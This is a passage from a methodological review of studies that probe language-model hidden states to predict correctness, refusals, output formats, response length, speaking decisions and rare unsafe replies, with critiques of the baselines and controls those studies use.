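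Weak tuning can also lower the measured added value of hidden states. For Qwen on multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues found an added value of 0.029 with logistic regression but only 0.005 with a small neural network, using the same vectors and the same baseline. A low added value may therefore reflect a poor choice or tuning of the hidden-state classifier.

Related prompts in the training and test sets raise the score of any predictor that can memorize. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so rows closely related to the test rows ended up in the training set and inflated the results. Splitting by source item fixes this, but similar items can still fall on both sides of the split. In the physics study, 71% of the held-out problem families shared a template cluster with at least one training family. This overlap favors probes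 over entropy or stated confidence, which have almost no capacity to memorize. When a probe is compared with a trained text baseline, the overlap can favor either one, because both can memorize.

A small lead also means little without an interval for the difference. Separate intervals for the two predictors are a poor substitute, because both predictors tend to fail on the same questions. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is

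√(0.04² + 0.04² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.04) ≈ 0.025

Treating the two as independent would give 0.057, more than twice as much. A paired bootstrap, like the one in the physics study, accounts for the correlation because it scores both predictors on the same draw. When a prompt has several answers, they have to be drawn together because they are not independent evidence. Li and colleagues had six answers per recall prompt, so they resampled whole prompts. Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the variation from training the classifiers on other questions.

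### Why random labels don't test for surface features

Many probing studies include a control with random labels, an idea they often trace to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a flexible probe might learn a task by memorizing it. They predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

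| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorize far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control task always gives a word the same tag, which makes pure memorization the best strategy. Pimentel and colleagues objected that this is unlike real language, in which a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

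The control depends on the same words occurring in training and testing, but in most studies of correctness, each prompt occurs only once. If researchers shuffle the labels across prompts, memorizing the training labels can't help with new prompts, so even a very flexible probe should score about 0.5. Researchers can then use the control to detect a programming error or related prompts that share labels across the split, but they learn little from it about how much the probe can memorize.

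Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on surface features. Suppose a model fails on long prompts, and a probe uses only prompt length. The probe does well with the real labels, but its score falls to 0.5 with shuffled labels because shuffling breaks the relation between length and label. A probe that detected real knowledge would show the same drop, because shuffling also breaks the relation between knowledge and label.

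In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail the model's response, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. From layer 16 onward, the probe beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which had not written any of the responses, reached 0.72, or about 60% as far above chance. The paper attributes the smaller model's result to ambiguity in the prompts, which any competent model represents.

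*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) uses shuffled labels as one control to rule out surface artifacts for its probes, whose best layers score 0.89 to 0.95, but shuffling labels doesn't test for such artifacts. Another control is a probe on layer 0, which has an AUROC of about 0.5. If that probe reads the last position of a chat template, its input is the same vector for every question, so it can't score anything else. The controls for question length (0.58 or less) and popularity (0.60 or less) do test surface features, but neither covers the words of the question.

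Shuffling labels only among examples that share a surface feature can test whether a probe relies on that feature alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on states from different positions in a model's reasoning, where the success rate varies by position. It shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so each position kept its success rate. A probe that used only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. The probes scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. A study of correctness could shuffle labels within topics or question types, but each control would test only for the features that define the groups.

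## Refusals and other choices the model makes itself

Most of the comparisons so far concern correctness, but Kazei argues that refusals should be easier to read from a hidden state. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so a model can name the wrong actor without representing anywhere that the name is wrong. A refusal comes entirely from the model's own computation, so he reasons that the late hidden state that produces it must also encode it.

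### What the argument guarantees

The final-layer state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the first token. Later tokens also depend on the states at earlier positions and on the tokens the model has already written, so this final-layer state doesn't have to contain any information about the response beyond what determines the first token's probabilities. If a model begins both its refusals and its answers with "I", the state might not distinguish them.

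If the first word settles the model's choice, the first-token probabilities contain the same information that a probe would find. The argument is therefore strongest where a probe adds least to the model's output.

Even when a model makes a choice itself, a probe won't necessarily predict that choice better than the prompt text does. If a model refuses all questions containing "2025" and no others, word counts predict its refusals perfectly. A model may also represent whether its answer is correct even when it doesn't need to, as Llama 3.2 3B's results on PopQA and TriviaQA suggest.

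The argument suggests that hidden states should tend to outperform the prompt text by a wider margin when predicting refusals than when predicting correctness, which researchers can test.

### Refusals and confident wrong answers

On ConfabQA, Kazei dropped the correct answers and trained probes to separate refusals from wrong answers. On PopQA and TriviaQA, he trained probes to separate Llama's refusals from all its other replies, using equal numbers of each. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows a correctness probe's lead over its own strongest baseline. On PopQA and TriviaQA, that column covers only the questions Llama tried to answer.

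| Questions | Model | Refusal probe | Strongest text baseline | Lead, refusals | Lead, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfabQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4 | 82.0 | +7.4 | +2.4 |
| ConfabQA | Gemma 2 2B | 83.9 | 67.6 | +16.3 | +1.7 |
| ConfabQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 93.6 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5 | 66.0 | +18.4 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 90.2 | 64.8 | +25.4 | +17.7 |

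The probe's lead over the text is clearly larger for refusals than for correctness in three of the five rows. On ConfabQA, Llama refused 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, so there is little to predict. Always guessing "refusal" is right 91.9% of the time, and the probe's lead of 2.2 points is within the variation between test folds. On PopQA, the probe could have led by much more, but its lead is slightly smaller for refusals than for correctness.

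All 147 of Qwen's refusals on ConfabQA were on post-cutoff questions, so a probe could predict refusals fairly well by detecting recent dates. When Kazei kept only the post-cutoff questions, the probe's lead grew to 9.6 points (87.0% against 77.4%), so dates don't explain the lead.

The labels are a bigger problem. When the labels came from the Gemini system instead of the small Qwen judge, the refusal probe's lead over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's lead rose to 9.8. The correctness probe then had the larger lead, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument.

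In 38 cases, the small judge labeled the reply a refusal and Gemini labeled it a wrong answer. Some of Qwen's "refusals" are false statements that sound cautious. Asked who was Treasury Secretary in January 2025, it replied, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury." A probe that detects how a reply will begin would match the small judge's labels more often than Gemini's.

### The word "As"

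Qwen's probe seems to detect how the reply will begin. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei applied the model's output matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores, to the probe's direction. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", some of them Chinese, and the eleventh was "there".

Kazei doesn't test the obvious baseline, which is the probability that Qwen's first token is "As". His four baselines use only the question and the annotator's labels. The paper therefore shows that Qwen's hidden state predicts refusals better than the prompt text does, but it doesn't show that the hidden state predicts them better than Qwen's own output probabilities do.

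His other experiments give some indication of how well the missing baseline would perform. He counted how many replies to small samples of post-cutoff questions began with a typical refusal word.

| Model | Refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 of 15 | 12 of 12 |

If Qwen's rates held for all 549 of its refusals and wrong answers, a rule that predicts a refusal whenever the most probable first token is on the list would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the probe. The samples are too small to show which is more accurate, but they make it doubtful that the probe would beat a first-token baseline for this model.

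For Gemma, the same rule would miss almost half of the refusals. A classifier trained on all the first-token probabilities might recognize other openings, such as "Regret". But Gemma's probe works best at layer 19 of 26, well before the output, and does much better than the text baseline. So of the three models, Gemma is the most likely to have a hidden state that adds information beyond the first token.

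On ConfabQA, Llama often starts with "I'm not aware of" and then answers anyway, so its first word can't distinguish refusals from answers. Kazei doesn't report how often this happens on PopQA and TriviaQA, where Llama's refusal probes have their largest leads.

Kazei also changed the hidden states directly, adding the refusal direction to the state at the end of the prompt for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. When the added vector was nearly as large as the state itself, 97% of the replies began with a refusal word, but only 30% were refusals. When he instead left the state unchanged and forced the first token to be "As", 37% were refusals. The direction thus controls the opening word, but the rest of the reply often does not continue as a refusal.

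Pushing the state the other way, by about a third of its size, turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers. Random pushes of that size changed at most one. The direction for correctness had no comparable effect. Strong pushes either way along it made 17% of wrong answers correct. This difference is better evidence for the argument than the probe scores, because it shows that pushing along one direction can switch a refusal on or off but can't supply a missing fact.

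### Answers, formats and refusals

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, covered more behaviors. They trained linear probes on the state at the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 18 of 32, to predict:

- the answer the model would give after writing an explanation, on 27 classification datasets
- whether it would decline to answer a question or refuse a harmful request
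- whether it would break a required output format
- whether it would give a low-confidence answer, as measured by token probabilities or by the model's own words

The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a cutoff. Otherwise, the model generates its reply as usual. To set the cutoff, Ashok and May borrow from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to control errors. They look for the lowest confidence level at or above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on a validation set are right. For example, suppose the probe is right on 92 of the 100 validation prompts where it is at least 80% confident, and on 170 of the 200 where it is at least 70% confident. A cutoff of 80% meets the target, but a cutoff of 70% doesn't, because only 85% of those predictions are right.

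The paper describes this as a provable guarantee, but standard conformal prediction limits the error rate over all cases, not over only those where the predictor gives a definite prediction. Accuracy fell as low as 84% when the probes predicted whether the model would follow a JSON format.

The share of prompts on which the probes were confident enough to make a prediction varied greatly. It was 83% on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests, where their predictions were right more than 90% of the time. It was 44% on SelfAware and 15% on KnownUnknown, two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, and typically about 4% for low-confidence answers.

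Ashok and May compare these probes only with chance. They test no classifier on the prompt text and no output probabilities, although a text classifier would be a strong baseline for several of the behaviors. In WildJailbreak, the model is instructed to refuse malicious requests, so a classifier that recognizes malicious wording should predict most refusals. The probes were also confident most often on this dataset. Even a constant guess would meet the 90% target on every prompt if the model behaved the same way 90% of the time.

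The results on classification answers raise the same question. Using the probe's prediction when it was confident, and letting the model write its explanation otherwise, reduced the computation needed for generation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average and never fell by more than 1.4 points. Ashok and May explain that the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong anyway. But they trained the probes on up to 50,000 examples per dataset, and the model's answers are mostly right on many of these tasks. A classifier trained on those answers can learn the task itself, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and a classifier that uses only word counts might do that well too.

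An output baseline would also be easy to run here, because one could ask the model to answer without an explanation and read the probabilities of the possible answers in a single pass over the prompt.

One of their results seems to support Kazei's argument. On multiple-choice questions, the probes could often predict which option the model would choose, but were close to chance at predicting whether it would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can't detect errors the model has no way to recognize. That can't be true of errors in general, since probes in many studies have predicted them from hidden states. Ashok and May's questions had only two options, so a blind guess was right half the time, which makes errors harder to predict.

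### Length, reasoning steps and story characters

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes could predict features of a whole response from hidden states before the model generated it. The probes were small neural networks, and the study covered base and fine-tuned versions of four model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| What the probe predicts | Prompts |
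|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the response | General requests |
| Number of reasoning steps | Math problems |
| Which of four animals appears in a story | The story's first sentence |
| Which option the model chooses after explaining | Common-sense questions |
| "Answer confidence" | Medical and science questions |
| "Factual consistency" | True and false statements |

The last two measure correctness, despite their names. "Answer confidence" records whether the model chose the right option, and "factual consistency" records whether it agreed with true statements and did not agree with false ones. The probes predicted both better than chance, whereas Ashok and May's probes for wrong answers scored near chance. The distinction between choices and correctness is therefore less sharp than Ashok and May's scores suggest.

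Dong and colleagues deliberately dropped stories that mentioned an animal in the first two words and replies that began with the chosen option, so the most probable first token can't reveal the answer in the remaining examples. The probabilities of other first tokens might still help predict it, but the paper doesn't test them.

It also doesn't test predictions from the prompt text alone, which is a more obvious alternative to using hidden states. A request to explain why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a request to name a capital city. A math problem with many conditions probably takes more steps. A story that begins on a walk through the woods is more likely to include a squirrel than one set at sea. For multiple-choice questions, another language model could predict the choice by answering the question itself, since two competent models will often choose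 the same option.

For response length, the researchers compared the probes with only one simpler method, asking the models to estimate the length of their answer before writing it. The base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better, far below the probes. But the probes had learned from thousands of examples, while the models were given at most a few in the prompt. The estimates also came from a separate run, and the changed prompt could have altered the length of the answer.

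Dong and colleagues take any prediction better than chance as evidence that a model plans its response. A classifier on word counts could also beat chance, and it contains no plan. They note that probes on early layers do worse, and conclude that the result can't come from simple statistical patterns in the input. But information about the prompt's earlier words reaches the last position through attention over successive layers, so a weak early-layer probe doesn't show how well a classifier that sees the whole prompt would do.

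To get more examples, the researchers cut responses off at random points before the key information and added the hidden states from those points to the dataset. If the main test scores include these examples, the scores partly reflect words the model had already written. A separate test by position suggests that those words don't fully explain the scores, since probes for story characters and answer confidence did well at the start of the response, worse in the middle and better again near the end.

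### Speaking or staying silent

If a model reasons before it acts, it may not have made its choice by the end of the prompt. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the decisions of Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or decide at once.

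| Version of the model | Position of the probe | Probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, reasons first | Before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Original, reasons first | After reasoning | 0.976 | – |
| Fine-tuned, decides at once | End of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the model reasons, the probe beats word counts by only 0.033, which is less than the text score typically varies between data splits (0.053). The decision is about as hard to read a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and becomes easy to read only at the end. Both versions make their own choice, but the decision can be read at the end of the prompt only in the version that decides at once. Kazei's argument therefore needs a condition about when the model decides.

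The text baseline matters here because a probe trained on conversations from different sources could succeed by recognizing the source. The points at which the assistant should speak come from specially written scenarios, while many of the other points come from ordinary dialogue. Mendi and Bent therefore tested within each kind of scenario, and the early probe's performance was then close to the text baseline's. They also chose the layer without using the test data.

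The result holds for three-line excerpts. On complete conversations, the probe modestly outperformed the text baseline even before reasoning, and a probe trained on the excerpts did little better than chance. The analysis of how the decision develops used only 196 examples.

For the fine-tuned version, the probe does far better than the text baseline (0.997 against 0.621), but it adds nothing to the output probabilities. This version replies with a single token, which means either speaking or staying silent. If it always picks the more probable token, comparing the two probabilities gives its decision exactly.

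An output baseline for the version that reasons first would have to come from asking the same model to decide without reasoning. The model then speaks in 98.9% of the cases where it should be silent, so those decisions are useless. Their probabilities might still rank the cases well, but Mendi and Bent don't report this comparison.

### Rare unsafe replies

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show how much of a model's behavior the prompt alone can predict. They looked for prompts that produce an unsafe reply only occasionally. If a prompt does so 2% of the time, five samples will all be safe 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but 150 samples will include at least one unsafe reply 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

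They sampled five replies to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and kept the prompts with no unsafe reply. In a separate run of 150 replies per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one unsafe reply to 790 of its 4,923 remaining prompts (16.0%), and Gemma 3n E4B did so for 214 of its 5,610 (3.8%).

The predictors were trained on the five-reply results for some prompts and then ranked the remaining prompts by risk. They used none of the 150 replies in training or ranking. The table shows how many times more often the tenth ranked riskiest produced an unsafe reply than the average remaining prompt did.

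| Ranking method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 35 text features, decision trees | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Embedding, decision trees | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Embedding and text features, decision trees | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Embedding and text features, logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Share of unsafe prompts among the 20 most similar | 2.31 | 1.82 |

Qwen gave unsafe replies to 41% of the prompts that the best text-based ranking placed in the riskiest tenth. On average across all the prompts, text predicts such replies well, even though the model itself determines each one. The labels are fairly noisy, since the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 replies.

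The choice of classifier made a large difference. With the same inputs, decision trees reached 2.54 for Qwen and logistic regression only 1.63, so a probe that beat the logistic regression might still do worse than the trees.

Repeated sampling can't distinguish between the remaining prompts in this test because all of them produced zero unsafe replies out of five. It did very well on the prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater set aside. Of the 771 prompts that produced an unsafe reply from Qwen in the first five samples, 764 did so again in the separate run. The study uses no hidden states or first-token probabilities, so it provides a baseline score for probes but doesn't test whether they can beat it.

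The table shows which predictors the five studies tested for each behavior. "No" marks a comparison that is missing from them.

| Behavior | Probe | Prompt text | Sentence embedding | Another model's states | First-token probabilities | Asking the model | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing instead of answering wrongly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Refusing harmful or unanswerable requests | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
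| Final answer after an explanation | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Format errors and low-confidence answers | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Response length | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning steps and story characters | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Speaking or staying silent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rare unsafe replies | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Tied by design |
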